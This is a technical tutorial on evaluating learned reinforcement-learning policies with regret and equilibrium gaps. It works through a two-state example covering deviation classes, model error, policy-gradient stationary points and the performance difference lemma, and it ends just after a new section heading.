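# Regret and equilibrium gaps: judging a learned policy when the optimal policy is unknown

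## The two measures and a worked example

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation a decision-maker can face. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions from rewards, produces policies for robots, pricing systems, game players and language models. One way to judge whether a policy is good enough to use is by its regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible policy. Another is by its equilibrium gap, the most that any permitted change to the policy would improve it. People usually want to know the regret, but it depends on the best policy, which is unknown. The equilibrium gap can often be computed because it requires only the policy and a set of changes to try, but how much it guarantees about the policy depends on how wide that set is.

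Many developers use neither measure. Ju and Lan (2024), in *Strongly-Polynomial Time and Validation Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods*, observe that people typically compare a learned policy with a competing algorithm or a threshold such as a human baseline, and that these comparisons do not certify optimality. A policy can outperform every alternative tested and still miss most of the available reward.

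### States, actions and values

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't help predict the next state or reward. An episode is one run from a starting state to the end.

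A process with two states is enough to show most of what can go wrong. Every episode starts in state s0, which offers two actions. STOP gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. GO gives a reward of 0 and leads to state s1. In s1 the actions are LEFT, with reward 0, and RIGHT, with reward 10, and both end the episode. Nothing in the process is random, so each expected reward equals the actual reward.

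The value of a policy π from a state s, written V^π(s), is the expected total reward from starting in s and following π to the end. Many definitions, including the one in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026), also contain a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. It keeps the total finite when a process can run forever. In problems of fixed length the factor is normally 1, which leaves rewards unchanged, and it is also 1 in the two-state example.

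The policy "STOP in s0, LEFT in s1" has value 1 from s0 and 0 from s1. It never reaches s1 when it starts in s0, but it must still specify an action for s1 because a policy covers every state.

The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected total reward of taking action a once in state s and following π from then on. The advantage is the difference between the two:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Under the policy STOP, LEFT, the action value of GO in s0 is 0, because GO gives no reward and the policy then takes LEFT in s1, which gives none either. The advantage of GO is therefore 0 − 1 = −1, even though a reward of 10 is available one step later. The advantage of RIGHT in s1 is 10 − 0 = 10. The actions the policy takes have an advantage of 0. In general, a policy's value in a state is the average of its action values there, weighted by the policy's own probabilities. The advantages therefore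 average to zero under those probabilities, so the largest advantage in a state is never negative.

### Regret and the equilibrium gap

Write V*(s) for the highest value that any policy achieves from s. The regret of π at s is then

Regret(π, s) = V*(s) − V^π(s)

In the example, we can find V* by working backwards from s1, where the best action is RIGHT, worth 10. In s0, GO followed by RIGHT is worth 0 + 10 and STOP is worth 1, so V*(s0) = 10. The policy STOP, LEFT has a regret of 10 − 1 = 9 at s0.

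Research on learning algorithms more often reports cumulative regret. *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* (2025) defines it in the usual way, as the sum over K episodes of the optimal value minus the value of the policy in use, which can change between episodes. A learner that repeats STOP for 100 episodes has a cumulative regret of 900. If it instead switches to GO, RIGHT after ten episodes, its cumulative regret stays at 90 and its final policy has a regret of 0. Cumulative regret therefore includes the shortfall from episodes during learning, which may not matter to someone judging one finished policy.

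The equilibrium gap replaces the best policy with a deviation class, a set Φ of changes that a test allows. Each change φ turns the policy π into some other policy φ(π). With J(π) for the expected total reward from the start of an episode,

Gap_Φ(π) = the maximum, over all φ in Φ, of J(φ(π)) − J(π)

Everything apart from the change stays fixed, including the rewards, the next-state probabilities and any other players' policies. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) states the definition for several agents who receive recommended actions from a mediator. There, a deviation maps a state and a recommended action to the action the agent actually takes. If no agent can gain more than ε through any deviation in Φ, the recommendations form an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium. In this paper, Φ must also contain the deviation that leaves every recommended action unchanged,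 so the gap is never below zero.

The most common deviation class allows a different action in the current state, then returns to the policy. The gain from such a change is that action's advantage, so the one-step gap at s is the largest advantage in that state. Ju and Lan call this gap the "advantage gap function" (they work with costs, so their signs are reversed) and show that if it is small in every state, regret is also small in every state.

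The example has only four policies that do not randomise, and they compare as follows.

| Policy (in s0, in s1) | Value from s0 | Regret at s0 | One-step gap at s0 | One-step gap at s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP, LEFT | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| STOP, RIGHT | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| GO, LEFT | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| GO, RIGHT | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policies in the top two rows behave identically from s0 and have the same regret, but their one-step gaps at s0 are 0 and 9. The gaps differ because the policies specify different actions in s1, which neither reaches from s0. If a policy would take RIGHT in s1, switching its action in s0 to GO earns 10 instead of 1. If it would take LEFT, the same switch loses 1, and switching only the action in s1 changes nothing because the episode stops in s0. Improving this second policy requires both changes, which together gain 10 − 1 = 9, but the one-step class does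 not include changing both actions.

Now suppose Φ is wide enough to allow a change to any policy. The maximum of J(φ(π)) is then the value of the best policy, so the equilibrium gap equals the regret, J(π*) − J(π), where π* is an optimal policy. In the example, the best alternative to STOP, LEFT is GO, RIGHT, which gains 9. Randomising does not help, since no mixture of the four policies earns more than 10. Tang and colleagues make the same point for any decision process with one agent, where a deviation amounts to taking another policy because nobody else influences what happens. Oren and colleagues reach the same conclusion by considering policy improvement. The optimal value and the current policy's value are both constants, so the new policy that comes closest to the optimal value is also the one that improves most on the current policy.

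So with a single decision-maker, the two measures differ only in how wide a range of alternative policies the learned policy is compared with. Intermediate ranges are also useful. Oren and colleagues allow the policy to change only in a chosen set of states, and show that finding the best such change amounts to solving another decision process derived from the first. In the example, measured from the start of an episode, no change at s0 alone or s1 alone gains anything, but the best change to both gains 9.

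With several players, the two no longer coincide. Even the widest class of deviations for one player keeps the other players' policies fixed, so a gap of zero means only that no player gains by deviating alone. Tang and colleagues point to a simple game with two equilibria that both have a gap of zero, though the players are better off in one than in the other.

The result of a test also depends on which states it covers. Computing the one-step gap only at the states STOP, LEFT visits gives 0 and misses the gap of 10 at s1. Some published equilibrium conditions have the same limitation. *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (D'Andrea and Light, 2026) proposes a condition for players who all learn at once: in every state that occurs with positive probability, no player can gain by changing their current action after seeing the state, given that everyone follows the existing policies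 from the next state onward. If we treat the two-state example as a one-player game, STOP, LEFT meets this condition because s1 never occurs, even though its regret is 9. It would fail the condition if some episodes began in s1.

Tang and colleagues construct a sharper example with two players. The learned policy matches an expert's policy in every state that occurs during play. The two policies differ only in one state, which is reached only if a player disobeys, so no amount of data from obedient play could reveal the difference. In a game of H steps, this difference lets one player gain H − 2 by deviating from the learned policy, whereas no player can gain by deviating from the expert's.

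### Where the measures come from

Regret comes from the study of bandits and online learning. A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, trace the subject to William Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials and Herbert Robbins's 1952 formalisation, and credit Lai and Robbins (1985) with pioneering the analysis of the version with random payoffs. Separately, James Hannan and David Blackwell began to study how to play a game repeatedly against an opponent. The equilibrium gap comes from game theory, where an equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Its one-step version also has a close relative in dynamic programming, which solves a decision problem backwards from its last step. In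 a finite game with observed moves, if no player can gain by changing a single move in any subgame, then no player can gain by any other deviation in any subgame. These subgames include those that play never reaches, which are the counterpart of s1. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note a similarity between the two measures, since in equilibrium a player has no incentive to behave differently, provided that the opponent does not react to the change.

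Because the two measures share an origin, their names are used inconsistently. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2013) uses "regret" for the largest gain from any deviation in a given set, which is the equilibrium gap, and Tang and colleagues follow this usage. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) finds several other senses. In decision theory, the word can mean an emotion or a worst-case criterion for choosing when probabilities are unknown. In online learning, it means the payoff lost while collecting data, and in work on pure exploration it means the shortfall of a final recommendation. Work on learning policies from fixed data often uses it for the value of the best policy minus the value of the learned one, which is the sense defined above.

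The word "gap" is also ambiguous. *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* defines a "suboptimality gap" as V*(s) − Q*(s, a), the loss from taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards. For STOP in s0 this is 10 − 1 = 9, while the one-step gap of the policy STOP, LEFT in the same state is 0. The suboptimality gap assumes optimal play after the first action, whereas the one-step gap assumes the policy being judged is followed. Interpreting a reported gap of zero therefore requires knowing which of the two it assumes.

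### Four numbers instead of two

All the figures so far describe the true environment M, the process that produces the next states and rewards. A planner usually has no access to M, so it works in M-hat, a learned model that approximates M. (As Rawat explains, "model" in reinforcement learning means the probabilities of next states and the rewards, which is narrower than what economists mean by the word.) Each of the two measures can be defined for either M or M-hat, which gives four numbers.

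Suppose M-hat is correct except that it gives RIGHT a reward of −1. We plan backwards in M-hat, starting from s1. There, LEFT is better because it is worth 0 and RIGHT is worth −1. In s0, STOP is better because it is worth 1 and GO is worth 0 + 0. The resulting policy is STOP in s0 and LEFT in s1.

In M-hat the optimal value from s0 is 1 and the policy achieves it, so the regret is 0. The advantage of GO is −1 and the advantage of RIGHT is −1 − 0 = −1, so the one-step gap is 0 in both states. Set beside the true figures, that gives:

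| | In the true environment M | In the estimated model M-hat |
|---|---|---|
| Regret at s0 | 9 | 0 |
| One-step gap | 0 at s0, 10 at s1 | 0 at s0, 0 at s1 |

The planner chose the best policy in M-hat, so both measures must be zero there, whatever M is like. The zeros on the right therefore show only that the planner calculated correctly. They would be more informative for a planner that only approximates the best policy in M-hat, because a positive value would show that its search had failed. The zero equilibrium gap on the left is more misleading, because it is measured in the true environment, where the policy still has a regret of 9.

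A developer can usually compute only the right-hand column exactly. M-hat is a table or a program, and if it is small enough, dynamic programming gives every value in it. M can only be sampled, but running the policy in it many times gives a good estimate of V^π in M. Estimating the true one-step gap in a state is harder, because someone has to put the system in that state, try each action and then let the policy continue. In the example, one trial of RIGHT in s1 would be enough, but following the policy never leads to that trial. True regret is harder still to estimate, because it depends on the value of an optimal policy, which nobody has found.

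Comparing predictions with results does not help either. M-hat predicts a total reward of 1 for STOP, LEFT, and every episode in M yields exactly 1, so the prediction is perfect even though the policy gets only a tenth of the reward it could. A program that refits its model to its own experience can stay in this position permanently. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) notes that the model and policy can settle into a pair that is self-consistent but suboptimal in the true environment.

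In the example, M-hat gets the order of the policies wrong. The policy GO, RIGHT earns 10 in M but −1 in M-hat, while STOP, LEFT earns 1 in both. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable when such a reversal occurs, with one policy strictly better than another under the true transitions but strictly worse under the approximate ones. That paper varies the transition probabilities and keeps the rewards fixed, whereas the error in M-hat is in a reward, but the reversal has the same form. The paper proves that reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of policies being compared is large, unless the approximate model ranks them all exactly as the true one does or assigns them all the same value.

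Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) make the same separation for robots in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*. They study planners that choose an action by generating a video of what each candidate action would do. They distinguish an action's expected utility in the world from the utility that the video model predicts, and define regret by the first. In one test, the planner must bring the tip of a robot arm to a target. It picks the action with the lowest predicted regret, based on a sharp video in which the tip reaches the target, but the action fails when the arm carries it out. After the model is corrected, the video is blurred and shows ghost images of the arm, but the planner picks the best available action, with a true regret of 0. Kim and colleagues can report that figure because the test runs in a physics simulator, where they can compare the outcomes of the other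 actions. For a planner without such access, they derive an upper bound on regret, but it has the usual problem that it "depends on the optimal policy π*, which is unknown".

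## Choosing what to compare the policy with

An equilibrium gap depends on which changes to the policy are allowed (the deviation class), so anyone testing a policy has to choose these first. Adding changes to the class cannot lower the gap, so a zero gap for a wide class implies a zero gap for every class inside it. A positive gap is informative in any class, because regret is at least as large as any gain found. Without further assumptions, though, a zero gap in a narrow class does not show that regret is small.

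The table lists the common choices, roughly from narrowest to widest, with the gain each gives for the policy STOP, LEFT in the two-state example. All gains are measured from s0, where the policy's regret is 9.

| Comparison | Gain for STOP, LEFT | What a zero gap certifies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small change of parameters | 0 | The value has no upward slope in any allowed direction | A gradient, which the policy's own episodes can supply |
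| One changed action | 0 | No single switch helps in the states tested | A trial of every action in every tested state |
| Several changed actions (here two) | 9 | No plan of that length helps before the policy resumes | A search over plans, whose number grows exponentially with their length |
| Any change inside a set of states S | 0 if S is s0 or s1 alone, 9 if it is both | No policy that differs only in S is better | Solving a decision process on the states in S |
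| The best policy in a restricted class | 9 if the class contains GO, RIGHT | No member of the class is better | Running every member, or a search that can need exponentially many samples |
| The best policy of all | 9 | The regret is zero | Solving the whole problem |

The restricted class has no fixed place in this order, because it can exclude the policies produced by changing a single action and still contain the best policy of all.

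### From one action to a set of states

Ju and Lan show that if changing a single action gains at most g in any state, regret is at most g/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, regret could be up to ten times g.

An example from Oren and colleagues comes close to that limit with a single state and γ = 0.9. The current policy takes an action that gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. A second action gives 10 and ends the episode, and a third gives 9 and returns to the same state. The second action has the largest one-step gain, 10, but always taking the third is worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. The third action's one-step gain is only 9 because it is calculated as if the old policy took over after that action and ended the episode.

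Longer changes find more of the gain and tighten the bound on regret. Taking the third action once and then the second earns 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18, and the best ten-action plan earns about 59. Any shortfall that remains after the best k actions is discounted by γ^k, so if no k-action plan gains more than g in any state, regret is at most g/(1 − γ^k). In this example, the bound is 100 for one action, about 95 for two and about 91 for ten, while the true regret is 90.

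A tester can also limit the changes to a set of states S, rather than limiting the number of changed actions, and solve the induced decision process that Oren and colleagues derive from the original one. This process includes only the decisions in S. When an action leads out of S, the old policy chooses the actions until the process returns to S. The rewards earned on the way, discounted for the number of steps, count as the reward of the action that led out. Solving the induced process gives new actions for the states in S, and the resulting policy does at least as well from every starting state as any other policy that agrees with the old one outside S.

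Building this process requires knowledge of what happens outside S. A cheaper version ends the episode on leaving S and pays out the old policy's value in the state reached. It needs only the transitions that start in S, plus values at the boundary. A program that learns from stored experience often has the transitions and can estimate the values. For every state s in S, Oren and colleagues prove that

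max_a Q^π(s, a) ≤ V_sub(s) ≤ V^new(s) ≤ V_S(s) ≤ V*(s)

Here V_sub is the optimal value in the process that takes less computation to solve, V^new is the true value of the policy it produces, and V_S is the best value that changes within S can achieve. Subtracting V^π(s) from every term gives a chain that starts at the one-step gap and ends at regret. If the process can never return to S after leaving it, the three middle terms are equal. If S contains every state, they all equal V*(s). The chain assumes exact values for the old policy, and an error in those values at the boundary carries over into the gap.

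The choice of states in S can matter more than their number. For the policy STOP, LEFT, the gap includes the gain of 9 only if S contains both s0 and s1, so a much larger set without s1 would still give a gap of 0.

### When one rule must cover several states

These comparisons assume that a policy can change its action in one state without changing it elsewhere. That fails if the agent can't tell two states apart. Suppose that s0 and s1 look identical and the agent has two buttons. Button A means STOP in s0 and LEFT in s1, and button B means GO in s0 and RIGHT in s1. A memoryless rule presses B with the same probability θ every time. Its value from s0 is

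J(θ) = (1 − θ) × 1 + θ × 10θ = 1 − θ + 10θ²

With θ = 0 the policy is STOP, LEFT, which has a value of 1. With θ = 1 it is GO, RIGHT, which has a value of 10, so the class contains the best policy. But at θ = 0 the slope is −1, and every θ between 0 and 0.1 gives a value below 1, so no small change to θ improves the policy there. A method that follows the slope uphill from any θ below 0.05 ends at θ = 0, with a regret of 9.

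The reward of 10 requires two presses of B, which happen with probability θ². At θ = 0.01, this reward adds an average of 0.001 per episode, while replacing STOP with GO loses 0.01. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) attributes such failures to the policy drawing each action independently. A sequence with m new actions then has a probability of order θ^m, so only sequences with one new action contribute to the slope at θ = 0.

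*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) uses a running example with two states, left and right. Staying left costs 1 per step, staying right is free, and moving between them costs 2. The policy chooses "right" with the same probability in both states. With a discount factor of 0.8 and 60% of starts on the left, always choosing "left" costs 5.4 on average and always choosing "right" costs 1.2. Always choosing "left" is nevertheless a local minimum of the cost. From the left state it costs 5, whereas choosing "right" once and then reverting costs 6.8. Switching to "right" lowers the total cost only if the agent chooses it at least four times in a row.

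DeWeese and Qu address this by drawing a deterministic rule at random and keeping it for k steps. With k = 2, the button rule presses B twice with probability θ and A otherwise, so its value is 1 + 9θ, which has slope +9 at θ = 0. They prove that their method's shortfall from the best deterministic policy in the class shrinks exponentially as k grows.

### When a stationary point is optimal

A policy is a stationary point if the value has no upward slope in any direction its class allows. Bhandari and Russo prove that every stationary point is globally optimal under four conditions:

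- The value is a differentiable function of the parameters.
- The class is closed under policy improvement. For every policy π in it, the class also contains a policy that takes the best action in every state, assuming that π takes over after that action.
- The one-period version of the problem has no suboptimal stationary points. In that version, the new parameters govern a single action, π governs the rest, and the average is over the states that π visits.
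- The starting distribution covers every state that an optimal policy visits.

The button class violates the second condition. At θ = 0, the best single action is STOP in s0 and RIGHT in s1, which would require A in one state and B in the other. So it is not enough for a class to contain the best policy. Classes that meet the conditions include the class of all randomised policies in a finite decision process and the class of threshold rules in a standard optimal stopping problem.

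Bhandari and Russo also find an exception for problems with a fixed number of steps. If each step has its own parameters, the class only has to contain an optimal policy. In that case, the starting distribution must cover every state that any policy in the class visits, and a weaker form of the third condition must hold. A step counter would therefore solve the button problem if some episodes started in s1.

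These conditions concern exact stationary points, but a computed slope is rarely exactly zero. Gradient domination covers the approximate case by bounding regret by a constant times the largest first-order improvement. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) derives the following form from the performance difference lemma, an identity for the gap between two policies' values:

V*(ρ) − V^π(ρ) ≤ C × max over π̄ of (π̄ − π)ᵀ∇V^π(μ)

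The parameters here are the action probabilities themselves, and π̄ ranges over all policies. The policy is judged on starting states drawn from ρ, while the test uses starting states drawn from μ. The constant C measures coverage and is the largest value, over all states, of how often an optimal policy started from ρ visits the state divided by how often π started from μ visits it.

Suppose the two states are again distinguishable and 5% of test episodes start in s1. The policy STOP, LEFT visits s1 only in those episodes, while the best policy from s0 visits it in every episode, so C = 20. Switching to RIGHT gives the largest first-order improvement, 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The bound is 20 × 0.5 = 10, close to the true regret of 9. If no test episode starts in s1, the improvement is 0 and C is infinite, so the bound gives no information.

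Better coverage doesn't necessarily fix a restricted class. With 5% of starts in s1, the slope of the button rule at θ = 0 is still negative: 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 10 = −0.45.

Coverage can also be too low to help in practice. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* constructs a chain of H + 2 states with a reward only at the far end. If a policy gives the useful action a probability below 1/4 in every state, its gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4), while its regret is at least about H/8. With H = 1,000, the gradient is below 10⁻¹¹⁹, so someone who looked only at the gradient would conclude that training had finished, even though the regret is at least 125.

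For classes that are not closed, Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation*, use a weaker condition called variational gradient dominance. A class satisfies it if every member's shortfall from the best member is at most ν times the largest first-order improvement available from that member within the class, plus a constant ε. They show that a general form of closure implies this condition, but not the reverse. Every class satisfies the condition for some ν and ε, but ε may have to be as large as the whole range of values. For the button class, the first-order improvement at θ = 0 is zero and the shortfall is 9, so ε must be at least 9.

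*Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Sherman, Koren and Mansour, 2025) estimates ν while training neural networks on two control tasks and two simplified Atari games. The estimates stayed moderate and fell to about 1 or below as training converged. This supports using small gradients as a sign of convergence, but it provides little information about ε. The paper measures each shortfall against the lowest cost reached in the same run, so a run stuck at a poor local optimum would also appear to have no shortfall.

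Even a perfect result under this condition means only that the policy is as good as the best one in its class. Suppose we rewire the buttons so that A means STOP and RIGHT, and B means GO and LEFT. The value becomes 1 + 9θ − 10θ², and the best rule in the class presses B 45% of the time and earns 3.025. Its gap within the class is zero, but its regret is 6.975.

### Adding a reference policy

If a reasonable policy already exists, a tester can include it in the comparison as a reference policy. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) does this for structured prediction, in which a program builds an output such as a sentence's parse tree through a series of decisions. The paper's algorithm, LOLS, follows the learned policy to some point and tries every action there. It then completes the output with the reference policy with probability β and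 with the learned policy otherwise. LOLS uses the resulting losses to train the next version of the policy.

With J for expected loss and T for the number of decisions, their guarantee is

β × (J(learned) − J(reference)) + (1 − β) × (sum of the T one-step gaps) < T × δ

The one-step gaps are averages over the states that the learned policy visits, and δ measures the error of the underlying learner. This error need not vanish with more data, even in an unrestricted class, because the learner must choose one action for a mixture of two continuations.

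The guarantee bounds the mixture, so one term can offset the other. If the reference is optimal, the first term can't be negative, and the one-step gaps must be small whenever δ is. If the reference is poor, the first term can be negative enough to offset large one-step gaps, but only if the learned policy is much better than the reference. A policy can satisfy the guarantee and still have high regret. For example, if the reference is GO, LEFT, the policy STOP, LEFT earns 1 more than the reference and has no one-step gap in the states it visits, so it satisfies the guarantee for any δ above zero, even though its regret is 9.

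In a parsing test with β = 0.5, mixing the continuations helped most when the reference was bad. LOLS attached 89.4% of words correctly, compared with 75.8% when the reference completed every output and 87.5% when the learned policy did. With an optimal reference, LOLS scored 90.5%, and completing every output with the reference scored 90.7%.

Chang and colleagues also asked whether an algorithm could control only the one-step gaps. They considered policies that depend only on how many decisions have passed, so each policy is a string of T zeros and ones, and each deviation flips one digit. For some loss functions, any algorithm that flips one digit at a time needs a number of updates exponential in T to reach a policy that no single flip improves, even if it knows every policy's exact loss. Checking a finished policy is much easier because it has only T neighbours.

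Later work has mostly dropped the reference and aimed at the best policy in a class, without assuming that the class contains an optimal one. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) examines how much better access to the environment helps and reports mostly negative results. A simulator that can return to any state already seen is not enough, even if the class contains an optimal policy. Starting episodes from a distribution that covers the state space well is not enough either. With such a distribution, two standard algorithms succeed when the class is closed under policy improvement but can fail when it merely contains an optimal policy.

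A theorem in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a class of 2^H policies for problems of H steps, with a starting distribution chosen so that no policy visits any state with more than six times the probability the distribution gives it. Any deterministic algorithm that must return a member of the class within 1/16 of the best needs a number of samples exponential in H on at least one such problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues obtain an efficient algorithm by combining both kinds of access, but only for problems in which a few hidden states generate all the observations, and under a stronger coverage condition.

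These theorems are about finding a good policy, but they are also relevant to testing a finished one, because ruling out a better policy in a large class requires much the same search.

### A rule for picking the comparison

A sensible rule is to compare the policy with the widest set of alternatives that can be assessed without guessing what happens in untried states. The size of that set depends on what the tester has to work with.

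If a simulator can start in any state, an evaluator can choose a set of states S and solve the process induced on it. S should include the states the current policy visits and those that plausible rival policies would reach. If the whole state space is small enough to solve, the evaluator can compute regret directly. If the simulator can return only to states it has already visited, the evaluator can test changes to several actions, starting from those states. In either case, the result describes the simulator, which may differ from the true environment.

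An evaluator who has a reference policy can run it and the learned policy from the same starting states and report the difference in value. The evaluator should report the one-step gap separately, since combining the two numbers can hide a poor result on either.

If a restricted policy class has few enough members, an evaluator can run them all. Otherwise, the comparison depends on whether the class is closed under policy improvement. If it is, a small first-order improvement bounds regret, provided that the starting states cover those an optimal policy visits and the one-period problem satisfies gradient domination. If the class is not closed, the evaluator can test alternatives by holding each one fixed for several steps, and describe the result as a shortfall from the best policy in the class.

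With only logged data, the policy is best compared with alternatives whose states and actions the log covers. A log of STOP, LEFT from s0 contains no instance of GO, so it can't support any of the six comparisons. If the log also contains GO followed by LEFT, it shows that GO has an advantage of −1 in s0 but gives no information about RIGHT. Even good coverage does not justify a claim about the best policy in a large class. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that coverage alone does not make that policy learnable from a log.

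## Computing the one-step gap and turning it into a regret bound

The one-step gap at a state is the most a policy can gain by changing its action there once and then continuing as before. To compute it, an evaluator needs either a known environment or a simulator that can start in any state.

1. Find the policy's value in every state. In a known environment these values solve a set of linear equations, one per state, in which V^π(s) equals the expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. With a simulator, the evaluator averages the total discounted reward over many runs from each state.
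2. Compute the advantage of every action. In a known environment, A^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V^π of the next state) − V^π(s), where r(s, a) is the expected reward. With a simulator, the evaluator starts runs in s, takes a once, follows π afterwards and subtracts V^π(s) from the average result.
3. Take the largest advantage in each state: g^π(s) = max_a A^π(s, a).

No step of this procedure uses the optimal policy. For the policy STOP, LEFT in the two-state example, it gives the gaps found earlier, 0 in s0 and 10 in s1.

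The last step, finding the largest advantage, is easy when there are few actions. Ju and Lan warn that it may be intractable when the actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, because the advantage can have many local peaks. A search that misses the best action underestimates the gap.

### The performance difference lemma

Advantages describe single changes, whereas regret compares whole policies. The performance difference lemma connects the two. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) cites Kakade and Langford (2002) as one of the first statements of it for discounted problems. For any two policies π and π′,

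V^π′(s) − V^π(s) = E[ Σ_t γ^t A^π(s_t, a_t) ]

The advantages on the right are those of the old policy π, but the states and actions come from following the new policy π′ from s.

The proof, as *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) sets it out, is a cancelling sum. At time t, the expected advantage of the new policy's action is the expectation of

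r_t + γV^π(s_{t+1}) − V^π(s_t)

Multiply this by γ^t and add up the terms from t = 0 to t = m. The old policy's value at each of the times 1 to m appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is the expectation of

(Σ from t = 0 to m of γ^t r_t) − V^π(s) + γ^(m+1) V^π(s_{m+1})

As m grows, the expected sum of rewards approaches V^π′(s). If γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the last term shrinks to zero, which proves the lemma. If every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, the last term is zero once the episode is over, so the lemma also holds with γ = 1.

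In the two-state example, take STOP, LEFT as the old policy and GO, RIGHT as the new one. The new policy takes GO in s0, with an advantage of −1, and then RIGHT in s1, with an advantage of 10. The total is 9, which is the regret of STOP, LEFT.

### Bounding regret from both sides

Ju and Lan use the lemma to bound regret in every state. In terms of rewards instead of their costs, the result is

g^π(s) ≤ V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ (largest gap in any state) / (1 − γ)

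For the upper bound, let the new policy in the lemma be an optimal one. The advantage at each step is at most the largest gap, and the weights 1, γ, γ², … sum to 1/(1 − γ).

For the lower bound, let the new policy take the action with the largest advantage in every state. That advantage is at least zero, so the policy never collects a negative one. At time 0 it is in s and collects g^π(s), so it improves on π by at least g^π(s), and an optimal policy does at least as well.

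Both bounds can hold with equality. Suppose there is one state, γ is 0.99, and the policy takes an action worth 0.1 less per step than the best one. Using the best action once gains 0.1, so the gap is 0.1. Using it at every step gains 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 10, so the regret is 10, which is the upper bound. If the process instead ends after one decision, the gap and the regret are both 0.1, which is the lower bound. A largest gap of 0.1 can therefore come with any regret from 0.1 to 10 at the state where it occurs, depending on how often the policy can repeat the mistake.

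When episodes have a fixed length, the upper bound on regret is the sum, over all steps, of the largest gap among the states that can occur at each step. For STOP, LEFT this gives 0 + 10 = 10, but the true regret is 9. For STOP, RIGHT it gives 9 + 0 = 9, which equals the true regret.

Together, the two bounds mean that regret is small in every state if and only if the gap is small in every state, up to a factor of 1/(1 − γ). Ju and Lan contrast this with most earlier guarantees for policy gradient methods, which bound regret only on average over the states that an optimal policy visits. That average can be small while regret in some states is large, and computing its weights requires knowing an optimal policy.

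### States the policy never visits

For STOP, LEFT, computing the gap only in the states that occur when the policy runs misses the gap of 10 in s1. Those states are the easiest to sample, but the visits in the lemma are those of the better policy, which goes to s1.

An evaluator who can't test every state can test a sample, but then needs to know how well the sample covers the optimal policy's visits. Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2016), in *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, prove a bound for this case. Let ν be the distribution from which the evaluator draws test states. Then

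average regret ≤ C / (1 − γ) × (average gap under ν)

The average on the left is over the starting states of interest. C is a coverage constant like the one in gradient domination, but here it is the largest value, across states, of the optimal policy's discounted share of visits divided by the share of tests under ν. It is again infinite if ν omits a state that the optimal policy visits.

In the two-state example, with visits per episode in place of discounted shares, the bound is again 10 with 5% of starts in s1. Any other share ε up to one half gives the same bound, because the average gap is 10ε and the multiplier is 1/ε. Even very rare tests of s1 are therefore enough if the advantages are exact, but not if they are noisy, because the multiplier also applies to the noise. At ε = 0.01, an error of 0.05 in the average gap changes the bound by 5.

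C depends on the unknown optimal policy, but drawing test states uniformly from n states guarantees that C is at most n. Substituting n for C gives a bound that is never tighter than the one from the largest gap, because the largest gap is at most n times the average.

Geist and colleagues also tried the average gap as a training objective, using randomly generated decision processes for which they could compute gradients exactly. Minimising the gap worked well only when the sampling distribution closely matched the distribution of states the optimal policy visits, whereas maximising the policy's average value worked well regardless of the sampling distribution. This result is a reason to train on value and use the gap to check the finished policy.

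### The one-shot deviation principle

If the gap is zero in every state, the upper bound on regret is zero too. This gives the one-shot deviation principle for a single decision-maker: a policy is optimal from every state if and only if the decision-maker cannot gain in any state by changing one action and then returning to the policy. The principle requires three conditions.

- The test must include every state, even those the policy never reaches. STOP, LEFT passes in s0 and fails in s1.
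- The decision-maker must be able to change the action in one state without changing it elsewhere. An agent that has to press the same button in s0 and s1 cannot do this.
- Either episodes must have a bounded length, or γ must be below 1 with bounded rewards.

A process with one state shows why the last condition matters. STOP gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode, while WAIT gives a reward of 0 and returns to the same state. There is no discounting and no time limit. The policy "always STOP" has value −1. Choosing WAIT once and then STOP also gives −1, so the gap is 0. Choosing WAIT forever gives 0, so the regret of "always STOP" is 1. The leftover term in the proof of the lemma stays at −1 however large m becomes.

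The principle also holds with γ = 0.99. Waiting once delays the cost and reduces it from 1 to 0.99, so the gap is 0.01. Dividing by 1 − γ gives the regret of 1, which an evaluator would miss by treating the gap as rounding error.

### Noise makes the gap look larger

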